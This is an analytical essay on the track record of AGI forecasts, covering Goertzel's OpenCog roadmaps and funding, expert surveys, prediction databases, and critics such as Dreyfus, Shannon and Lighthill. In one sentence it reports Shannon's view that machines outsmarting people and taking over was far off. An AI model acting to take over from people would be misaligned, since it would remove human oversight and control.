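The first stage is the most informative because the team had the money for most of it. A Hong Kong government grant was already funding six programmers' work on game characters. By the time of his 2013 proposal, Goertzel could report various research prototypes that controlled characters in virtual worlds. He also estimated that a machine with the intelligence of a small child was another five years away.

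"Toddler-level" is loose enough that the prototypes could arguably qualify, but the plan for the first two years was more specific. By March 2012, a character was to play hide-and-seek in a world of blocks, which requires some idea of what the other player can see, and build itself better hiding places between rounds. Yet in their 2011 draft, Goertzel and Yu put learning a game such as tag or hide-and-seek, from watching and talking, in the fourth year of the $3 million project. Learning a new game is harder than playing one that programmers have prepared for. Even so, the team used "toddler" both for something it planned to do in two years with the money in hand and for something it expected to need four years and $3 million more.

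The second stage is easier to judge because it concerned how complete OpenCog was. *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) said that complex designs for AGI "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". It projected that a new roadmap to human-level AGI "could potentially be completed in a decade or less", but that forecast is too hedged to score.

The best-known product of the next few years was Sophia, a humanoid robot whose software team Goertzel led. Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen in 2017, but this does not show that it could learn. OpenCog never ran a laboratory as an artificial scientist.

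Other people have since achieved some of the roadmap's goals. By about 2023, chatbots could hold the simple English dialogue described in the first stage, so that stage counts as "met late by others using other methods", with a delay ratio of about 6.5. Chatbots are also capable virtual assistants. Goertzel says that today's models are not yet AGI, but if they are, the ratio for the human-level stage is about 1.5.

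### How much money there was

In 2020 Goertzel blamed a lack of money for the missed roadmap. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, a 2026 statement, he recalled that raising funds for AGI was "very, very, very hard" for most of his career. The record of grants supports this account. He received about $360,000 from Epstein over about 17 years, much of it in small amounts, including $3,000 for drinks and snacks at a conference. The largest grant was a research fellowship of about $100,000 in 2001.

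Some of Epstein's money helped OpenCog obtain Hong Kong government grants that required matching private funds. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, Mycroft found that Epstein committed at least $113,000 to OpenCog between 2010 and 2015 and helped it secure at least HK$8.9 million, or roughly $1.1 million. Mycroft reported no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

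These grants total about $250,000 a year. OpenCog also had help from a Chinese university and from Goertzel's consulting companies, so the actual total was higher. But the known grants were only a sixth of the $1.5 million a year that Goertzel had given in 2008 as the minimum that might produce striking results, and a fortieth of the $10 million he called ample, so those years were not a fair test of his 2008 forecast.

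Webmind grew to 130 people, with up to 50 scientists and engineers on the AI program, and Goertzel agreed in 2008 that it had been well funded for a brief period. During that period the team twice believed it was nearly finished, and both times problems with the software stopped it, not a lack of money. Goertzel wrote that there "wasn't really any way to speed up" the work, because research means running into dead ends and backing out of them. He wished he'd had five years of funding from the start, which would have lasted until about 2003. Nobody can know what the team would have built by then, but by his own account the early dates were too short even for a team that had money.

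Lack of money doesn't explain why the roadmap's first stage failed either, because most of that stage was funded. It is a better explanation for the later stages, but Goertzel and Yu expected the toddler to attract the funding for those. They called it a "Sputnik of AGI", a demonstration so striking that companies and governments would rush to pay for the next steps. Their forecast therefore included the later funding, but neither the toddler nor that funding appeared.

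SingularityNET, a company led by Goertzel, raised larger sums in December 2017 by selling digital tokens to the public. FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017) reproduces the announcement. The company's business was a marketplace where developers could buy and sell AI services, so it had to pay for more than building AGI. But Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

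It is unclear how much of the $36 million went to OpenCog. An eighth of it would have covered the cheap version of the 2008 plan, at $1.5 million a year for three years. The whole sum would have covered less than four years of the amply funded version. If the money met the condition, the forecast period of three to ten years started around January 2018 and ends in 2028. Counting from when the money arrived has the odd result that a prediction of AGI within ten years could still be on time twenty years after it was made.

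### Testing a forecast when the money never came

If a builder's forecasts all depend on funding that never arrives, the builder can keep making them for decades without being proved wrong. The forecasts may be honest and well judged, but a funder deciding whether to believe the next one has no record of results to check and needs other evidence.

If a forecast depends on funding, and no money comes and little work gets done, the builder's estimate of the work remaining should stay about the same. Goertzel's estimates, given in years, fit this fairly well. He put human-level AGI about four years away in 2001, six in 2006, five in 2007 and eight in 2013. Critics who mock him for always being a few years from success overlook that his forecasts depended on funding.

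The cost estimates are harder to defend. The 2011 estimate for a machine with the intelligence of a small child was $3 million. The 2013 estimate for a similar machine, with some extra skills in fields such as genetics and theorem-proving, was $9 million a year for five years, or $45 million. Goertzel thought that moving some of the work to cheaper countries could cut the cost by a factor of 3.4. That would still be about $13 million, more than four times the 2011 estimate, even after two more years of partly funded work. Either the 2011 figure was far too low, or the team had since learned that the job was bigger than it had thought.

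Goertzel's estimates of how much he had already built support the same conclusion. He called Webmind three-quarters finished in 2001. Novamente was "maybe 40 percent complete" in early 2007. In 2011 OpenCog's code, which had grown out of Novamente's, covered roughly 40% of the design. These were different designs, and starting again may have been the right decision each time. But the estimate was still about 40% after four years, even though people were writing code throughout. Either the design grew or the team replaced old code as fast as it added new code, and a forecast based on the remaining 60% would account for neither.

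A builder can also promise intermediate results that outsiders can check. In 2001 Goertzel had no intelligence test for Webmind and thought it was too early to devise one. He relied on his own understanding of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. OpenCog later set goals that were much easier to check. *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, another plan among the Epstein papers, gave half-yearly dates for trying a robot on parts of a standard intelligence test for young children. The trials would start with vocabulary in 2013 and finish with copying patterns in blocks and putting objects together by April 2015.

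This schedule was the easiest in the series to check, but Goertzel says his scheme for testing AI systems and robots this way never got funded. He adds that current language models, and models that control robots, would pass the tests, though he does not consider these models AGI. He was already worried in 2013 that a program with a lot of knowledge might game the tests. So a robot that met every date might not have had the general intelligence the tests were supposed to detect.

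The later success of AI companies gives some support to Goertzel's argument about funding. It shows that progress towards general systems can depend heavily on money, and that most investors ignored the goal for years. But these companies have spent far more than $80 million, on methods that Goertzel thought insufficient, so we can't infer from their success what OpenCog would have done with the same resources. If anything, their spending suggests that his cost estimates were too low.

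### Hyperon in 2026

The current system is OpenCog Hyperon. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe it in *OpenCog Hyperon* as a "mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite" based on similar principles. The old roadmap was supposed to end that same year with a machine improving its own code.

The ASI Alliance, a group of projects with Goertzel as chief executive, has released Hyperon as a framework in which researchers and developers can experiment with neural networks, logic, evolutionary learning and other methods. According to the announcement, the Atomspace and Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, are now much faster and more scalable. Goertzel said there was "still work to be done". These are improvements to the tools for building an AGI, and Webmind had also made that kind of progress by early 2001. IT Brief UK reported that MeTTa is also meant to be the main language for contracts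 on the alliance's blockchain, so it is even harder to tell how much of the spending is for AGI.

In February 2026 Goertzel presented *Hyperclaw*, a layer of software that coordinates language models, symbolic reasoning programs and other components through Hyperon. The design still combines different methods, but some of them, such as language models, now come from outside his own projects.

Goertzel still forecasts AGI within a few years. Florida Atlantic University's *Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society* lists a 2023 talk he gave titled "AGI is 5 Years Away!", which implies AGI by 2028. In it, he argued that language models fall short of genuine autonomy. He had also forecast five years for Novamente in 2007, but by 2023 AI companies had plenty of money.

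### Yudkowsky's seed AI and Voss's Adaptive AI

Two other builders of the period wanted to reach general intelligence with small teams. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that at first planned to build a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve its own design. Each improvement would make the program better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky compared the point where this process would sustain itself to a nuclear reaction going critical. In 2001 he guessed that the process would reach that point "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", as quoted by Boys Who Cried AI, an online list of AI predictions.

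The list puts the prediction under 2010, which is a little unfair because he allowed until 2020. Nothing like it had happened by 2020 either, so the verdict is "not met". The delay ratio is at least 1.3 (25 ÷ 19) for 2020 and at least 2.8 for 2010. He deserves credit for giving both a range and a most likely date, which hardly any other builder did, although the range was wide and he put the most likely date near its early end.

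In 2008 the institute helped Novamente create OpenCog, but Goertzel said he and Yudkowsky had not been working closely together. Yudkowsky later argued that AGI was too dangerous to build.

In 2001 Peter Voss, who founded the company Adaptive AI, gave an explanation for why nobody had yet built a general intelligence. As Goertzel reported it, 80% of AI researchers did not want to work on the problem. Of those who did, journals and funders pushed 80% into other work, and 80% of the remainder started from wrong ideas. That leaves 0.8% of researchers, and Voss thought that nearly all of these lacked the resources to pursue their ideas. The percentages were not measurements. But a builder who accepted this account could remain hopeful about his own project despite decades of failure by others, because it implied that hardly anybody had made a proper attempt.

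Voss was still working towards AGI many years later. *The Secret is Out* ties each stage of his plan to what the system can do rather than to a date, so no stage can be late. His company plans to look for commercial partners as the system approaches fully autonomous learning, and the system is then meant to teach itself science and engineering to graduate level. Voss intends to check each milestone with the company's own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, so outsiders could in principle judge whether the system has reached it.

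## Surveys and databases of AI forecasts

Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Lenat chose to give dates. Surveys also collect forecasts from people who would never have volunteered them, and databases contain enough forecasts to show whether the famous ones were typical. The earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI dates from 1972, and Muehlhauser knew of no other conducted before 2005.

### The poll of 1972

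*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) published estimates from 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or close to machine intelligence, of how long it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Donald Michie, who worked at Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence, warned that nobody had an objective basis for such predictions. Muehlhauser, citing a table that other researchers printed the same year, reports that 27% of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

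Michie's article has only a graph, which is easy to misread. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports five values from it as percentages (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25), but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. It would be normal for 62 of 67 people to answer a given question, and their answers would split 29% (the three smallest values combined), 31% and 40%, close to the printed table.

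Grace pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* (January 2015) that almost three-quarters of the respondents could still be right. The 50-year date passed in 2022, before any machine had the general intelligence of an adult, so about 59% of the respondents predicted it too early. The delay ratio is at least 54 ÷ 20 = 2.7 for those who said 20 years, but only about 1.1 for those who said 50.

The respondents were much more cautious than Simon and Minsky had been. This doesn't prove that the two founders were unusual in their own time, because the 1972 poll followed fifteen years of disappointing results. Some details of the poll are also lost. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran it. He didn't explain how the 67 people were chosen, and they don't seem to have said how confident they were.

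### Twenty-one people at AGI-09

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists the respondents as eleven academics, including six doctoral students, six lead researchers at independent AI organisations and technology companies, two researchers at large corporations, an administrator and a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

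The respondents dated four milestones: passing the Turing test (passing for a person in conversation), doing the work of a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing people altogether. For each, they gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% sure it would be reached. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020, 2040 and 2075 as the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the Turing test. Müller and Bostrom give the medians for third-grade work and Nobel-level science, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the one for superhuman AI.

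| Milestone | Median date | Position in December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school work | 2030 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 | 0.7 |
| Turing test | 2040 | Chatbots had passed five-minute versions by 2025 | 0.5 for the short version |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Superhuman AI | 2045 | Not yet due | None yet |

Only the 10% date for the Turing test has passed. A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance by 2020 expects it not to have happened by then, so that date alone doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate. The median dates are more informative. None has passed yet, but one milestone arrived before its median date and another arguably did. These two milestones have the first delay ratios below 1 in the builders' record.

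The Turing test result depends on the length of the conversation. Some respondents asked which version the survey meant, and the organisers told them to assume an hour-long test, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute test with tricks. The third-grade result also needs a caveat, because one respondent predicted that better language processing might pass a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Chatbots do far more than that exam requires, but they came to pass it in roughly the way this respondent described.

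These median dates are for a scenario with no great increase in funding. The respondents also estimated the dates if AGI research received $100 billion a year, though some of them read $1 billion because of a typing error, and their answers moved by only a few years. Several thought that so much money would slow the work down because researchers would turn to administration and making money, and some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning. Goertzel and colleagues argued that these doubts were sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money, and they were probably right. However, companies later spent money on that scale, and the early milestones came sooner than the respondents had expected.

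*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most respondents also favoured an "integrative" approach, meaning a hybrid design like OpenCog's. Large neural networks reached the easier milestones first, so the group was wrong about the method, and it was also too pessimistic about the timing.

With 21 respondents, a median can depend on one or two answers. Elhefnawy (2010) counted the best guesses and found that eleven respondents expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine answered "never". If two of the eleven had answered "never", the median would have been "never" instead of 2045.

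### The same question in other rooms

Three years before AGI-09, attendees at AI@50, a conference celebrating the anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, gave almost the opposite answer. They included all the workshop's surviving participants and many prominent AI researchers. The organisers asked them when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Only six expected it within ten years, which did not happen.

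Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their own results broadly agreed with this poll, because both showed that significant numbers of informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. That reading is generous, since 81% of the poll's respondents put it more than fifty years away or ruled it out. The results may differ partly because of the wording, since simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than passing a Turing test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a later survey of AI researchers, the median date differed by more than 69 years between two definitions of the goal. The audiences also differed, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend a conference about building it.

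In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be an even chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Because every group got the same question, Müller and Bostrom could separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the wording.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
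| People at two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The AGI group expected human-level AI about ten years sooner than the other groups. It was also the most likely to respond, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives as a reason to doubt that the sample represented the AI field as a whole. The group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and its median forecast matched the overall median of 2040. People who quote 2040 as the view of "AI experts" are therefore citing a sample in which AGI enthusiasts were by far the largest group.

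Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches would contribute most, and respondents could choose several. The survey started just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, but only 40% chose neural networks. Respondents also chose cognitive science (48%), logic-based systems (21%), and integrated cognitive architectures (42%), the kind of design that hybrid projects were building. Experts in general, not only the builders, failed to see which method was about to become dominant.

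### How 95 predictions became 95 dates

Surveys from before 2005 are so rare that researchers studying older forecasts have to collect published predictions. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, paid two researchers to search the literature back to 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these in a 2012 paper.

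To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong turned each one into a single year. *AI timeline prediction data* lists his rules. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If someone predicted only a weaker machine, or only a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it. Under these rules, Good's 1959 guess of about 1972 to 1989 would become 1980.

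Other wordings are harder to convert to a single year. Minsky's 1967 forecast of "within a generation" means 1997 if it is read as a deadline, or 1982 if it is read as a range and converted to its midpoint. Both readings can be defended, even though they differ by fifteen years, and the choice matters most for long forecasts. Armstrong decided such cases by reading extracts from the sources.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that the dates experts predicted for AI varied widely, often by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and 39% of the non-experts (13 of 33) put AI 16 to 25 years away. When Armstrong and Sotala graphed the time between each prediction and the date it gave, the results for the two groups looked almost identical, and those for 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. They concluded that expert judgment added nothing to predictions of when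 AI would arrive.

This result, the database's best known, is wrong, though it circulated for four years before the error was reported. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, explained that he had coded the data one way and that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the codes meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

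The comparison would have been weak even with the right labels. Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity by eye, and with groups of 62 and 33, they could easily have missed a real difference of twenty percentage points. Similar dates also don't show that experts know nothing, because journalists and amateurs often get their dates from experts.

Some of the paper's findings still hold after the correction. The 95 predicted dates differ so much that most must be badly wrong, however the forecasters are labelled. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 dates fall 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is a real cluster. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of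 it. They also argue, independently of the spreadsheet, that people get good at judgements when they soon learn whether they were right, which someone predicting AGI in twenty years can't do.

### AI Impacts' smaller database

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, cleaned and reanalysed the list. It deleted duplicates, averages from large surveys, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year in which the prediction implied AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year in which it implied AI was less likely than not to exist. A prediction that says only "there will be no AI by 2080" has only the second date.

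AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among predictions made since 2000, the median year by which forecasters thought AI was more likely than not was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey was in the same direction but smaller, at ten years rather than 18. For almost any year this century, the share of forecasters who expected AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers. AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier in the period, which could explain part of the gap.

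AI Impacts classed the early builders with other AI researchers, so its database has no AGI researchers before 2000. Seven such people gave dates before 2000, with a median of 1988. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole list. If each prediction had an even chance of being shorter than the median, all six would be shorter only 1.6% of the time. The founders' generation was therefore probably more optimistic than later forecasters, though six predictions is a very small sample and some came from people who influenced one another.

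Optimists may also be more likely to announce their views. AI Impacts tested this by comparing survey answers with published statements from similar people, and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later on average. The effect is less clear for AGI researchers. The AGI-09 median was seven years later than the median of published statements, but interviews with AGI researchers gave a median two years earlier. Those interviews are also in the database, so they are a poor check on it.

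### Whose forecasts got in

The forecasts in the database came from a small social world. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into four categories: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These numbers add up to 75, not 65, so the 29 is most likely a misprint for 19. That would also fit Muehlhauser's statement that the first three categories make up about 70% of the list, since their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75.

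Most of the forecasts come from three circles, two of which had ties to the people who searched for them. The Singularity Institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and Yudkowsky was active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found a different set of forecasts. He came across several that belonged in the collection but were missing from it.

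Many of the people in the database were not builders. Kruel's interviewees included a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist, as well as Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Builders from the 1970s and 1980s are almost absent. The search found only three forecasts that individuals made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computer power. The Japanese government and DARPA also published their targets during those years, and Lenat began forecasting when Cyc would learn by reading. But these forecasts concerned particular systems and abilities, so a search for predictions of human-level AI would miss them.

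### Builders who gave no date

Most early AI papers gave no timetable, which can badly distort the record of forecasts. Suppose that 20 of 100 builders expect success within twenty years and 80 expect it much later or have no idea. If half of the optimists publish a date and only a tenth of the others do, the record will contain ten early dates and eight late ones. A historian would conclude that most builders were optimists, although four-fifths were not. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names two likely sources of this bias: optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

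In the article that reported the 1972 poll, Michie listed seven abilities that a basic "working model" of an intelligent system would need, such as planning, recovering from mistakes and learning from past failures. Each already existed in some experimental program, though he thought that learning general rules from examples was still the least understood. He wrote that complete models at the most primitive level "now seem not very far off", but left the time from there to near-human intelligence as "a topic for separate consideration". He published 67 other people's opinions on the date but did not give his own. McCarthy had decided by April 1972 that nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing.

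Researchers may also avoid forecasts to protect their funding rather than out of caution, so they may privately be as optimistic as those who give dates to win grants. In June 1972 Michie, McCarthy and eight other researchers met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence, and some of them said it was too early to speculate. Powell (2023), a historian, argues that this was disingenuous and partly a response to threats to their funding. British researchers had reason to worry, because the government soon stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

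It is also hard to show that a builder never gave a date. Pei Wang designed NARS, a program meant to reason sensibly with too little knowledge and time. His views on what would count as an AI "roughly as good as humans" are on record partly because Kruel asked him in an interview. Soar, a general problem-solving design that Newell and two colleagues began in the early 1980s, has a large literature, and showing that its builders never named a year would require searching all of it. Without that search, Soar is not evidence of either caution or optimism.

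### Builders as a group

No one can calculate a success rate for early AGI builders from these collections, because nobody knows how many forecasts the builders made or how many builders made none. The best-supported finding is that people working directly on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This difference appears both in answers to the same survey question and in published statements, although the survey and the statements may include some of the same people.

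The builders' published median forecast for human-level AI was 2033, and the other researchers' was 2051. The builders will therefore have been closer if it arrives before 2042, which looks likely at the pace of progress in 2026. Most of the AGI-09 respondents seem to have been wrong about the design, even if their dates turn out to be right.

Builders also seem to have been much more cautious about the field than about their own systems. The AGI-09 respondents expected AI to pass the Turing test in 31 years. Two years later, OpenCog's roadmap projected human-level AGI in about ten years. These were mostly different people, but Goertzel showed the same gap in 2007, when he suggested 2020 for the field and five years for Novamente if it was funded. Evidence that builders judged the field fairly well therefore doesn't justify trusting the dates they gave for their own systems.

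## Whether critics and hardware extrapolators did better

A missed forecast reflects worse on the builders if others had good reason at the time to expect the miss. Critics examined the builders' programs and argued that their methods would not work on harder problems. A few forecasters focused less on the programs than on when computers would be as powerful as brains.

### Dreyfus and the undefended rook

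In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI work led by Newell and Simon. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

Dreyfus first compared forecasts with results. In 1960 the builder of a geometry program predicted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. Also in 1960, a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. In 1957 another researcher expected that in about two years a machine would be able to read a whole printed page at a glance. Even Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, thought in 1959 that a reliable print reader was five years away, which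 was also too early.

Game playing, problem solving and translation had all succeeded quickly on easy cases and then progressed very little. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. Dreyfus looked for the cause in records of people thinking aloud. One chess player began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through possible moves. A person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player could not have found the undefended rook by checking every piece and every defender. Dreyfus called noticing the piece "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out.

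He thought people managed this because they can keep a great deal at the edge of their attention, tell what is essential from what is incidental, and leave meanings vague until they need to be precise. His example was betting on a horse. A bettor can usually decide from the horse's age and past results, but occasionally it matters more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all it would sometimes miss the deciding fact.

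From this he predicted further progress where rules are simple and complete, as in checkers and elementary logic. He expected little progress in chess, and none in ordinary language or in recognizing varied and distorted patterns. He concluded that AI was close to its limit and that intelligent machines would have to be "non-digital automata".

Armstrong and colleagues call these criticisms astoundingly prescient and say that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poorly argued, but came to much the same view after reading it. Hand-written rules did fail at translation and vision, largely because of ambiguity and context, and Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions had not come true by their 1967 deadline.

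Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, but Deep Blue beat the world champion, mainly by counting out moves at enormous speed. His larger mistake was assuming that a digital computer could never do anything like zeroing in. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which runs on digital hardware, judges positions by recognising patterns. By Wollowski's count, neural networks had overtaken people in all of Dreyfus's stalled areas except problem solving. That exception has been hard to maintain since November 2026, when a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used as their example of a problem nobody could predict a solution date for.

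Muehlhauser suggests a more charitable reading of Dreyfus, in which "digital computer" often meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. That reading makes some passages defensible, but not Dreyfus's call for non-digital machines. Armstrong and colleagues also make Dreyfus sound more cautious than he was by quoting him as saying that the boundary "may be near", when he wrote that it "is near".

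The mathematician Seymour Papert wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that none could. That is a good objection to Dreyfus's claims about what was impossible, but it doesn't answer his evidence that the existing programs had stopped improving.

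It is less clear whether an AI researcher in 1965 should have listened to Dreyfus. He had no background in computing, and Armstrong and colleagues think it was reasonable to find him implausible. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but probably not after more than 40. He admits he can't know how he would have read Dreyfus's report without hindsight.

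### Shannon's doubts

Claude Shannon was an insider who had founded information theory and signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that a computer can imitate another machine only if somebody can describe that machine in full detail, and that nobody could describe the brain that way. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job.

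That is a fair description of a neural network, which spreads what it has learned over many connections. Shannon was wrong to think it would need a different kind of machine, since ordinary digital chips can simulate a neural network. But he identified the feature that the symbolic programs lacked, and he warned that such a design might be very hard to invent.

In a 1963 article he was more specific about timing. He expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, the approach of Newell and Simon, but that prediction is too vague to score. He thought simulated neural networks had a long-range future but would produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two unless brain science made a breakthrough. That was right, and cautious, since AlexNet was 49 years away. He thought the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future"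 and might never arise.

Shannon gave no date for human-level AI, so he has no delay ratio. His views still matter for judging Simon and Minsky, who based their dates on their confidence in a method. Shannon was at least as eminent and had much the same information, but he did not share that confidence.

### Lighthill and the replies

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work in AI, for his opinion of the field. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

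Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the problem that Goertzel later hoped to solve by combining methods in OpenCog. Doubling the options at each of five steps multiplies the possible sequences by 32, so a modest increase in what a program knows can leave it with too many sequences to search. Lighthill found that programs worked only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, and that general problem solvers had always disappointed.

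Lighthill also wrote that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn and use a large body of knowledge to appear in the 20th century. Respected scientists had just written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. No such system appeared by then, as Lighthill had predicted. His report helped end most British funding for AI, but that doesn't explain the outcome, because American researchers kept their funding and didn't build one either.

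His judgements of particular tasks were less reliable. He thought programs could learn to recognise speech from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. About twenty years later, DARPA's systems recognised 10,000 words. He also expected AI to split within 25 years into industrial automation and the study of the brain. Much of the field became specialised, but it never divided in that way.

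The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that it was too early to know whether heuristics could cope with large amounts of knowledge, and called Lighthill's doubts "almost an act of faith". The computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with Lighthill.

McCarthy answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He complained that Lighthill had left no room for AI's main scientific aim, the study of how any problem solver, living or not, represents and uses information. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to reduce it. This was true, but it did not show that heuristics would reduce it enough.

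McCarthy also conceded that inventors of general schemes such as the General Problem Solver had published predictions with dates, and that "regrettably they were mistaken". He wished they would express their hopes more guardedly. He had himself bet £250 that chess programs would be better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best program that year.

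### Methods, dates and possibility

| Critic | Methods of the day | Dates | Possibility of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1961–63 | Right that vision and language needed a different design | Right, though he gave no year | Left open |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Right about language and vision, wrong about chess | Right that Simon's ten years were too few | Wrong about what digital computers could do |
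| Lighthill, 1973 | Right that general problem solvers would not scale up | Right up to 2000 | Declined to look past 2000 |

All three judged the methods better than the builders did. Their success with dates is less impressive, because "not soon" was easy to get right. Anyone who said each year from 1957 to 2006 that AGI was more than twenty years away would have been right all fifty times without knowing anything about AI. That person would probably start being wrong soon afterwards, with no warning.

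These are also the critics whom people remember. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 book against AI that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive, since brains are evidently intelligent without violating the theorem, and stopped reading after four chapters. A funder in the early 1960s who trusted critics in general would have trusted Taube too.

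### When computers would match the brain

Hardware forecasters need figures for how much computing the brain does, how much a computer of a given price does, and how fast computers improve. Hans Moravec worked through the calculation most fully in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998).

Moravec began with the retina, because researchers understood fairly well how it detects edges and movement. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the same job. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. A good desktop computer of the time could run about a billion, which left a gap of 100,000 times, or nearly 17 doublings. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would close the gap in 25 years, around 2023, and Moravec's own estimate was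 the 2020s.

The brain estimate is the weakest part of the extrapolation, but when computing power doubles steadily, mistakes in that estimate change the predicted date surprisingly little. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than Moravec thought, computers need ten more doublings, which adds 15 years. This is one reason people with quite different brain estimates arrived at similar dates.

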